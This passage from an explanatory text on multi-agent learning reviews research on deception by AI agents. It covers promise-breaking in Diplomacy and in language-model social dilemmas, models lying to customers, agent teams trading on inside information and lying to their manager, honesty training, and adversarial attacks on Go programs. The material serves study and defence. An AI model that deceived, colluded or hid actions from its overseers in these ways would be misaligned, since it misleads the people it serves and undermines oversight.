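where $p_{-i}$ is what the others announced. The temptation is 0 if both firms in the standards game have announced A, and 2 if both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have announced cooperation. A designer can calculate it for every set of announcements in advance. It assumes that the other players keep their promises, and it does not cover claims about payoffs.

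### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested punishment as a defence against negotiating programs that break their word. Their paper, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, draws on earlier research into how cooperation evolves. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to capture most of its supply centres. Players need allies because one player's units can support another's. They negotiate before each turn, then all move at once, and the rules allow them to break any agreement.

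Kramár and colleagues took programs that had learned to play without talking and let pairs of them agree on their next moves. Each program simulated the next turn under various deals and looked for one that gave both sides a fair share of the gains. The programs then met several kinds of opponent:

| Program | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | Keeps every agreement | Wins up to 2.49 times as often as silent programs |
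| Conditional deviator | Makes its best move, assuming its partner keeps the agreement | Wins two to three times as often as negotiators |
| Binary negotiator | Stops dealing with anyone who breaks an agreement | Greatly reduces the deviator's advantage or reverses it |
| Sanctioning agent | Also tries to lower the deviator's chance of winning | Wins more often than deviators when most players are sanctioning agents |
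| Learned deviator | Waits for a good moment to break an agreement | Wins 1.0–1.7% more often than sanctioning agents |

After a breach, a sanctioning agent chooses the move that maximises

$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is its own estimated chance of winning, $V_j$ is the deviator's, and α is set at 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and leaves the deviator with 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. The agent chooses the second move, which costs it 3 percentage points and the deviator 10.

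Kramár and colleagues tuned the learned deviator against six sanctioning agents. It keeps its agreements until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the others are too weak to retaliate. After tuning, it kept 99.7–99.8% of its agreements. When the agreements were simple promises of peace, its first breach came on average at turn 82, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won just over half of the games in which it broke its word.

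Sanctions stop deterring a deceiver near the end of the game, or whenever its victims can no longer hurt it. When many players break agreements, sanctions also do more harm to the agent imposing them, because it gives up some of its own chances each time it punishes someone. Kramár and colleagues found that sanctioning agents may then do better if they stop punishing, or if they break agreements themselves.

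The learned deviator's small advantage probably understates what a deceiver could gain, because the deviator could only choose when to first break an agreement, and after that it went back to making whatever move looked best. The setting also favours punishment, since everyone sees every move and no program breaks an agreement by accident.

### Working out what a broken proposal would be worth

A player can also examine a proposal before accepting it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector called CTRL-D for Diplomacy, which compares what would happen if the proposer kept its promise with what would happen if it did not. Suppose player *j* asks player *i* to play $\hat a_i$ and promises to play $\hat a_j$ in return. Player *i* had planned to play $a_i$, and *j* might really play $a_j$. The detector calculates three numbers:

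$$\text{bait}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$

$$\text{switch}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$

$$\text{edge}=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

In the standards game, the first firm plans to choose B. The second firm proposes that both choose A, but it might then choose B itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player proposes cooperation when both would otherwise defect.

| | Standards game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
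|---|---|---|
| Bait: listener's gain from agreeing if the promise is kept | 3 | −2 |
| Switch: listener's loss if the promise is broken | 3 | 3 |
| Edge: a promise-breaker's gain from the listener's agreement | −3 | 4 |

If the first firm agreed and the second broke its promise, the first would lose as much as the listener does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the edge is negative in the standards game, so the second firm has no reason to lie. The edge therefore applies the earlier credibility test to a specific proposal.

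Diplomacy has too many moves for a payoff table, so CTRL-D takes its estimates from Cicero, a Diplomacy program developed by Meta. CTRL-D translates each message into moves, calculates the three numbers, and passes them with the message's text to a classifier. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 45.5% of the messages, and only 9.5% of those were lies, compared with the 8% expected from flagging at random.

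CTRL-D missed 61 lies, although Wongkamjan and colleagues say they wanted to catch as many as possible. Of these, 41 contained no explicit proposal that the detector could evaluate, so a deceiver could avoid detection by keeping promises vague. On a larger set of games, including some played by Cicero, human reviewers judged 73% of CTRL-D's flags correct, but the reviewers could check only whether players' moves matched their explicit promises.

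### Promises between language models

Language-model agents often break promises, but how often depends heavily on the game. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six one-round games in groups of three to five. They departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and most models' reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters had written the announcements, so the models had not made the promises themselves, and some of the breaches harmed nobody.

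Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let models make their own promises. In each of ten rounds, groups of five models wrote private plans, made announcements in turn and then acted. The study ran 20 trials of each combination of models and game. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its promises in one game and 96.7% in another. The rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games with the most broken promises, the models had described more than 90% of the breaches in their private plans, though a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

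The number of broken promises is a poor measure of harm. In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but they all do worse if everyone orders it. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises but still did well, averaging 2.99 each, because they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke promises almost as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and got 2.00.

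A lone Llama agent did badly among other models, averaging 0.82 with four GPT-5.2 agents, which got 2.37 each, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, which got 2.62. When the others announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama ordered it and they ordered the expensive one. This continued for all ten rounds, even though every agent rated the others' trustworthiness after each round. Announcing last, after hearing the others, made Llama's results worse.

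When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, about 90% of their first-round announcements were false. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal. Their ratings of each other rose to about 4 out of 5, but honest announcements did not lead them to cooperate, and they still earned only 2.00 each.

### Skill at lying and willingness to lie

Many studies use hidden-role games such as Mafia, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Because deceiving is part of those players' role, these games measure how well they deceive rather than whether they would choose to. *SocialGym* (2026) compares ten models, including GPT-5-mini and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception, and others were the reverse, so a designer cannot assume that a model that deceives well will also detect deception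 well.

Skill at deception is also hard to measure, because a score based on detection depends on the detector as well as the liars. Kao and Vats (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, ran 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents and judged the deception by how accurately GPT-4-Turbo could identify the mafia from transcripts.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared lying for gain with lying under instruction. It tested 18 models on customer-service cases where the customer was owed something, such as a refund. Each model first had to show that it knew what the customer was owed. It then served the customer, having been given either a business reason to refuse or an explicit instruction to deny the claim and invent an excuse.

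Models lied in about 25% of cases when they had only an incentive to lie, and in about 69% when instructed to. With suspicious customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's lying rate was 9% without instruction and 88% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was 53% and 86%. The two models behaved similarly when instructed but very differently otherwise, so instructed role-play is good evidence of what a model can do but weak evidence of what it will do unprompted. The instructed version also gave the models a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not account for the whole increase in lying.

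Experiments can encourage agents to lie without instructing them to. *When Agents Lie* told its agents to maximise their own outcome, then asked them separately what they planned to do and what they would announce. Asking these as separate questions hints that the answers might differ.

In *Four Bridges* (2026), by Casey, Simeone and colleagues, four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, worth 2 to an agent alone in the room, 1 each to a pair and nothing to a larger group. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses 1. Only one agent knows which room this is. If that agent tells the others, the highest average payoff they can all get is 1.5, with two eating alone and two sharing. If one agent enters the death room, the other three can each get 2.

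Casey and colleagues ran 49 games with each of eight models as the informed agent. By their definition, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This broad definition includes proposing the death room to another agent, which Claude Opus 5 did in 90% of its games and most people would call deceptive. It also includes keeping quiet or going along with a plan that puts someone else there, which is mostly what Grok 4.6 did. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Similarly, *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger in which language models playing the hidden-role game Among Us deceived mainly by equivocating. A detector for false statements alone would miss much of this deception.

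### Deception by groups of agents

A firm that splits a task among several agents may also find it harder to keep them honest. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put seven open-weight models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and gave them inside information about a merger. Either one agent did the whole job, or three agents divided it into gathering information, recommending a strategy and making the trade. Nobody told them to use the information illegally or to hide it. The experimenters ran 100 trials for each combination of model, instructions, type of pressure and team structure.

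| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on inside information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid this from the manager, then lied again when asked directly | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The teams deceived more mainly because they made the illegal trade more often. After such a trade, single agents gave a deceptive report 90.8% of the time and teams 91.4%, and almost all of them kept up the lie under questioning. The division of labour may explain part of the difference, because one team member's job was to pass on private as well as public information. So the trial does not show that discussion alone makes agents less honest.

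The remedy that Onyame and colleagues tested, called PACT, starts by training a small model on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading. This model becomes the teacher. The student, usually a larger model, gets similar training and then writes its own answers to new prompts. At each word, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next word *v*, and adjusts the student to reduce

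$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The sum is large when the student favours words that the teacher considers unlikely, so the student learns to avoid them in the situations its own answers lead to.

Ordinary honesty training cut persistent deception by teams from 62% to 30%, and the full method, PACT, cut it to 15%. For single agents, the rate fell from 31% to 16% with ordinary training and to 6% with PACT. Scores on three tests of general ability fell by at most about 3 percentage points. But in one test with a high risk of detection, teams of Llama 3.1 8B agents deceived more often after PACT (14% of runs) than after ordinary training (12%). Onyame and colleagues measured deception in only one simulated task, and a firm can't train its rival's agents this way.

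### Choosing a remedy

When a rival could gain by being believed falsely, a designer has several options:

| Remedy | What it requires | How a deceiver adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Records that the speaker cannot alter | Makes claims that nobody can check, or leaves things out |
| Binding contract | Precise terms and an enforcer | Lies before signing, or exploits whatever the terms leave out |
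| Deposit | A trusted holder and a reliable way to judge breaches | Breaks its word when the gain exceeds the deposit |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and a shared record | Returns under a new name, or saves its breach for a large stake |
| Sanctions | Visible breaches and the power to punish | Waits until the victim cannot retaliate |
| Ignoring messages | Nothing | Misleads through its actions |

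Verification works best on factual claims. In the customer-service experiment, simulated customers facing the 11 models that lied most caught 72% of the lies told for gain if they started out suspicious, but only 32% if they were trusting. Both groups heard about the same number of lies, so checking helped expose lies but didn't deter them. Revealing that someone has information can also help. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception collapsed in six of the eight models, perhaps because silence now looked suspicious.

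A promise about future actions can't be checked when it is made, so a contract or deposit suits it better. Suppose the firms in the standards game are alternating, and the second firm deposits 3.5 before each round of A, to be forfeited if it chooses B. Choosing B then leaves it with at most −0.5, while choosing A gives it at least 0, so the first firm can safely choose A. If whoever holds the deposit notices only half of all breaches, the deposit must be more than 6. Deposits become expensive for honest partners who sometimes breach by accident. Even with a deposit of 3.5, a 5% accident rate would cost the second firm about 0.18 per round of A. If a forfeited deposit goes to the first firm, that firm gains by alleging a breach, so someone else should judge whether one occurred.

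Enforcing a contract doesn't undo the effect of lies told before it was signed. If the second firm exaggerated its outside option to negotiate a payoff of 3 instead of 2, enforcement protects the extra 1. Contracts that leave the parties more freedom may also benefit them less. In the game Diplomacy, programs that could agree only to keep the peace won up to 56% more often than programs that didn't communicate, while those that agreed on exact moves won up to 149% more often.

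Kramár and colleagues suggest supplementing sanctions with reputation systems and courts but did not test either. A reputation helps only if players act on it, as the lone Llama agent's losses show. Reputation systems also need stable partnerships or a record that follows players from one partner to the next. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which repeated play sustained cooperation less well when partners changed.

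Ignoring messages is safest when one action is best no matter what the other players do. This is the case in the diner's dilemma, where Llama would have earned more by disregarding every promise. Ignoring messages is harmful when players need to coordinate. In *Four Bridges*, agents that challenged a warning entered the death room twice as often as agents that did not.

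## Testing a learner against deceivers

A designer who has chosen a learning rule and its defences still has to find out whether they work. Good results with ordinary partners are weak evidence, because ordinary partners don't search for the learner's weaknesses. A better test has four steps:

1. Freeze the learning rule. The learner still learns within each game, but every game starts from the same state and the designer changes nothing in between.
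2. Compute or train an opponent that earns as much as it can against that rule.
3. Record how much less the learner earns against this opponent than against a truthful one with the same payoffs. Also record how much more the opponent earns than it would with its best fixed strategy.
4. Run the learner with honest partners, with and without its defence, and record what the defence costs.

If the deceiver leads, its best fixed strategy earns the Stackelberg value. If it follows, the baseline is to give its true best response every time, which is the best it can do honestly.

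### A small test in the standards game

Suppose the first firm leads for 100 rounds without knowing whether the second firm is flexible or can build only on B. It starts with trial rounds in which it always chooses A. If the second firm matches it even once, the first firm stays on A for good. Otherwise it switches to B for good after the last trial. A trusting version of this learner runs one trial, and a defended version runs 67.

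A flexible firm can earn 100 in total by matching on A throughout, or 3(100 − *k*) by holding out through *k* trials and then earning 3 per round. Holding out earns more for any *k* up to 66, so the best opponent holds out in those cases. The table gives averages per round and adds a version with 11 trials. The figures are illustrative calculations from the payoffs, not experimental results.

| Trial rounds | Learner's loss to the best opponent | Opponent's gain over honest play | Cost of the defence with a B-only partner |
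|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusting) | 2.01 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 11 | 2.11 | 1.67 | 0.10 |
| 67 (defended) | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The deceiver refuses A once against the trusting learner, and the two then match on B for 99 rounds. The learner averages 0.99 instead of 3, and the deceiver averages 2.97 instead of 1. Against the defended learner, the opponent does best by being truthful. But the defended learner matches a genuine B-only partner in only 33 rounds, so it averages 0.33 instead of 0.99. Honest flexible partners match every version of the learner on A from the start.

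With the defence, the learner gains 2.01 per round with each flexible firm that would otherwise lie, but loses 0.66 with each B-only firm. The defence is therefore worth having if would-be liars are more than about a third as common as B-only firms among the learner's likely partners.

Testing the version with 11 trials only against an impatient firm would miss its weakness. Eleven trials are enough to deter a firm that values each round 10% less than the one before, but a patient firm still lies, and the learner ends up slightly worse off than if it had run only one trial.

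### What optimised opponents found in Go programs

The best evidence for testing with optimised opponents comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze KataGo and trained opponents only to beat it. These opponents could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not see inside it.

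Wang and colleagues' first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, although training it took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The patched program played about evenly with the original.

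When they repeated the attack, a new opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Yet human amateurs could beat both opponents. Training against itself had made KataGo extremely strong without removing either weakness.

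Later defences mostly stopped the attacks they were designed for. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. After further training with 8% of the computing used for the defence, the attacker won 92% of games. Another attacker found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

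For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against. But a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it when the defender searched 512 positions per move, and training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. The third defence, a different type of neural network, also lost to ring attacks. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, all of which people find easy to counter.

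The win rates against KataGo are a poor guide to how often a coopetitive learner would fail. Go is zero-sum, so KataGo never has to cooperate. It also doesn't learn during a match, and the attackers make it misjudge the board rather than their intentions. Tseng and colleagues point out that resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well in ordinary games of Go. In the standards game there is a conflict, because the defended learner does worse with honest B-only partners.

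The testing method does carry over. A designer should train an opponent against the exact learner that will be deployed, and train a new one after every fix. A failed attack is little proof that the learner is safe, because attacks like those of Wang and colleagues give only a lower limit on what the best opponent could gain, as they note.

### Weak attackers and short games

An attacker can be weak because it doesn't plan ahead. Ahmadi and colleagues show this with a game like the following, in which the learner follows the leader and plays Left if its two actions are tied. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first.

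| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker plays Up** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Attacker plays Down** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |

Down gives the attacker a higher payoff whatever the learner does, so an attacker that maximises its payoff in each round always plays Down. The learner then always plays Left, and the attacker earns 1 per round. If the attacker instead alternates, starting with Up, the learner plays Right every time the attacker plays Down. The attacker earns 10 in every second round, an average of 5 per round.

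An honest leader could earn almost as much by playing Up slightly more than half the time. If an attacker earns less than the best fixed strategy, it is too weak a test, and its failure is not evidence that the learner is robust. In small games, a tester can avoid this problem by computing the best attack exactly with dynamic programming. In larger games, it makes sense to train several attackers from different starting points and report the most damaging one.

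A test should also last as long as the learner's real relationships will, because short tests can mislead. Against exponential weights, the Up and Down attack earns much less per round in a short game than in a long one, so a short test would hide most of the danger. It would also make rules with vanishing swap regret look worse than they are, because their protection takes time to build up. Similarly, the defended firm's 67 trials in the standards game are enough for a game of 100 rounds, but in a game of 1,000 rounds a liar could go through all of them and still average 2.8.

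### Coopetition-Gym

Designers can take some of their test games from Coopetition-Gym, which Pant and Yu described in May 2026. It contains twenty environments, five each on interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity. Games have two to six players and last 40 to 200 rounds. In each round, every player chooses how much of its resources to put into cooperation.

Pant and Yu trained sixteen algorithms in these environments with each of the three rewards described earlier (own payoff, weighted and average) and compared them with simple strategies. Under the weighted reward, tit-for-tat, adapted to copy the partner's last level of cooperation, outscored twelve of the sixteen trained algorithms in the reciprocity group.

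The choice of reward often changed which algorithms did best. Independent algorithms train each player only on what that player sees, while centrally trained ones learn from all the players' information. In an environment modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent algorithm beat the best centrally trained one by 8.1% when players cared only about their own payoffs, but trailed by 1.7% with the weighted reward and 3.5% with the average. The leader changed between the first two rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. A ranking is therefore useful to a designer only if it comes from the reward the learner will pursue.

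Coopetition-Gym also has two exploitation audits, which check whether one player can gain at the others' expense. In one, all the players cooperate at the same level until one of them cuts its contribution in half. In the other, everyone starts from 50% cooperation and one player deviates on a set schedule, such as defecting from some point in the second half of the game. Sudden late defection was not exploitative in any of 504 tests. Gradually reducing cooperation over the last fifth of the game was exploitative in six environments, but the deviator gained at most 0.41%.

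The audits replay fixed actions, so they test the payoffs built into the environments, not the trained algorithms. Pant and Yu note that the first audit gives the same result for every algorithm. They still cite the late-defection tests as evidence that trained players don't exploit their partners in this way, but tests without trained players can't show that.

### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

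Melting Pot mainly tests how learners cope with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, and it now has more than 250. Each scenario puts the agents being tested into a small simulated world with a "background population" of players prepared in advance. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the world but not the background players, and get no further training before meeting them. This identifies learners that cooperate well only with the partners they trained with.

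A high score can be misleading even when an agent's partners are unfamiliar. In a Melting Pot contest, 23 teams entered agents for 51 scenarios they had not seen. The score was the average payoff of the agents under test. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used labels for the social abilities each scenario demands to estimate each entry's abilities from the scenarios in which it did well or badly. The top entries were more likely to score highly where the scenario demanded no cooperative ability, while some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. The organisers also reported that the winner used hard-coded behaviour tailored to particular worlds.

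Tešić and colleagues infer that at least one leading team may have aimed for scenarios where cooperation wasn't needed. They also say the labels need improvement, so the accuracy of the ability estimates is limited by the quality of those labels. Still, a designer should report results separately for scenarios that reward cooperation and those that don't, because a single average would hide the fact that a learner defends itself by never cooperating.

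A more recent contest tested language-model agents in a similar way. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes five text-based settings, including haggling, a labour dispute and friends choosing a pub. The agents played with background players that their developers had not seen, as well as the agents from the five best entries. Most background players were inclined to cooperate, but the organisers included some that were not, to check whether agents could recognise when cooperation was a bad idea.

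### Deceivers that the platforms leave out

Coopetition-Gym has scripted players that cooperate and then defect, but Pant and Yu acknowledge that they did not test players that learn to deceive. A player can only choose its level of cooperation, so it can't make a false promise or compete in a separate way, such as by undercutting a partner's price or sabotaging the partner's work.

Melting Pot lists deception among the things agents need to understand, and a background player may behave deceptively. But every agent tested faces the same background players, so they can't look for one learner's weaknesses. The agents under test also get no further training, so the scenarios can't test whether an opponent that hides its skill could exploit what they would learn over many games. The Concordia agents can negotiate, and therefore lie, but their partners were also prepared without reference to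 the agent under test.

On all three platforms, the payoffs come directly from the environment. To include a deceiver that falsifies the learner's results or copies its private price tests, the tester would have to build an extra channel.

A designer can still start from these environments. The main change is to replace one of the prepared partners with an opponent trained against the frozen learner. It also helps to reserve a few attackers for the final test, because the Go defenders did well against the attacks they had trained on but badly against new ones.
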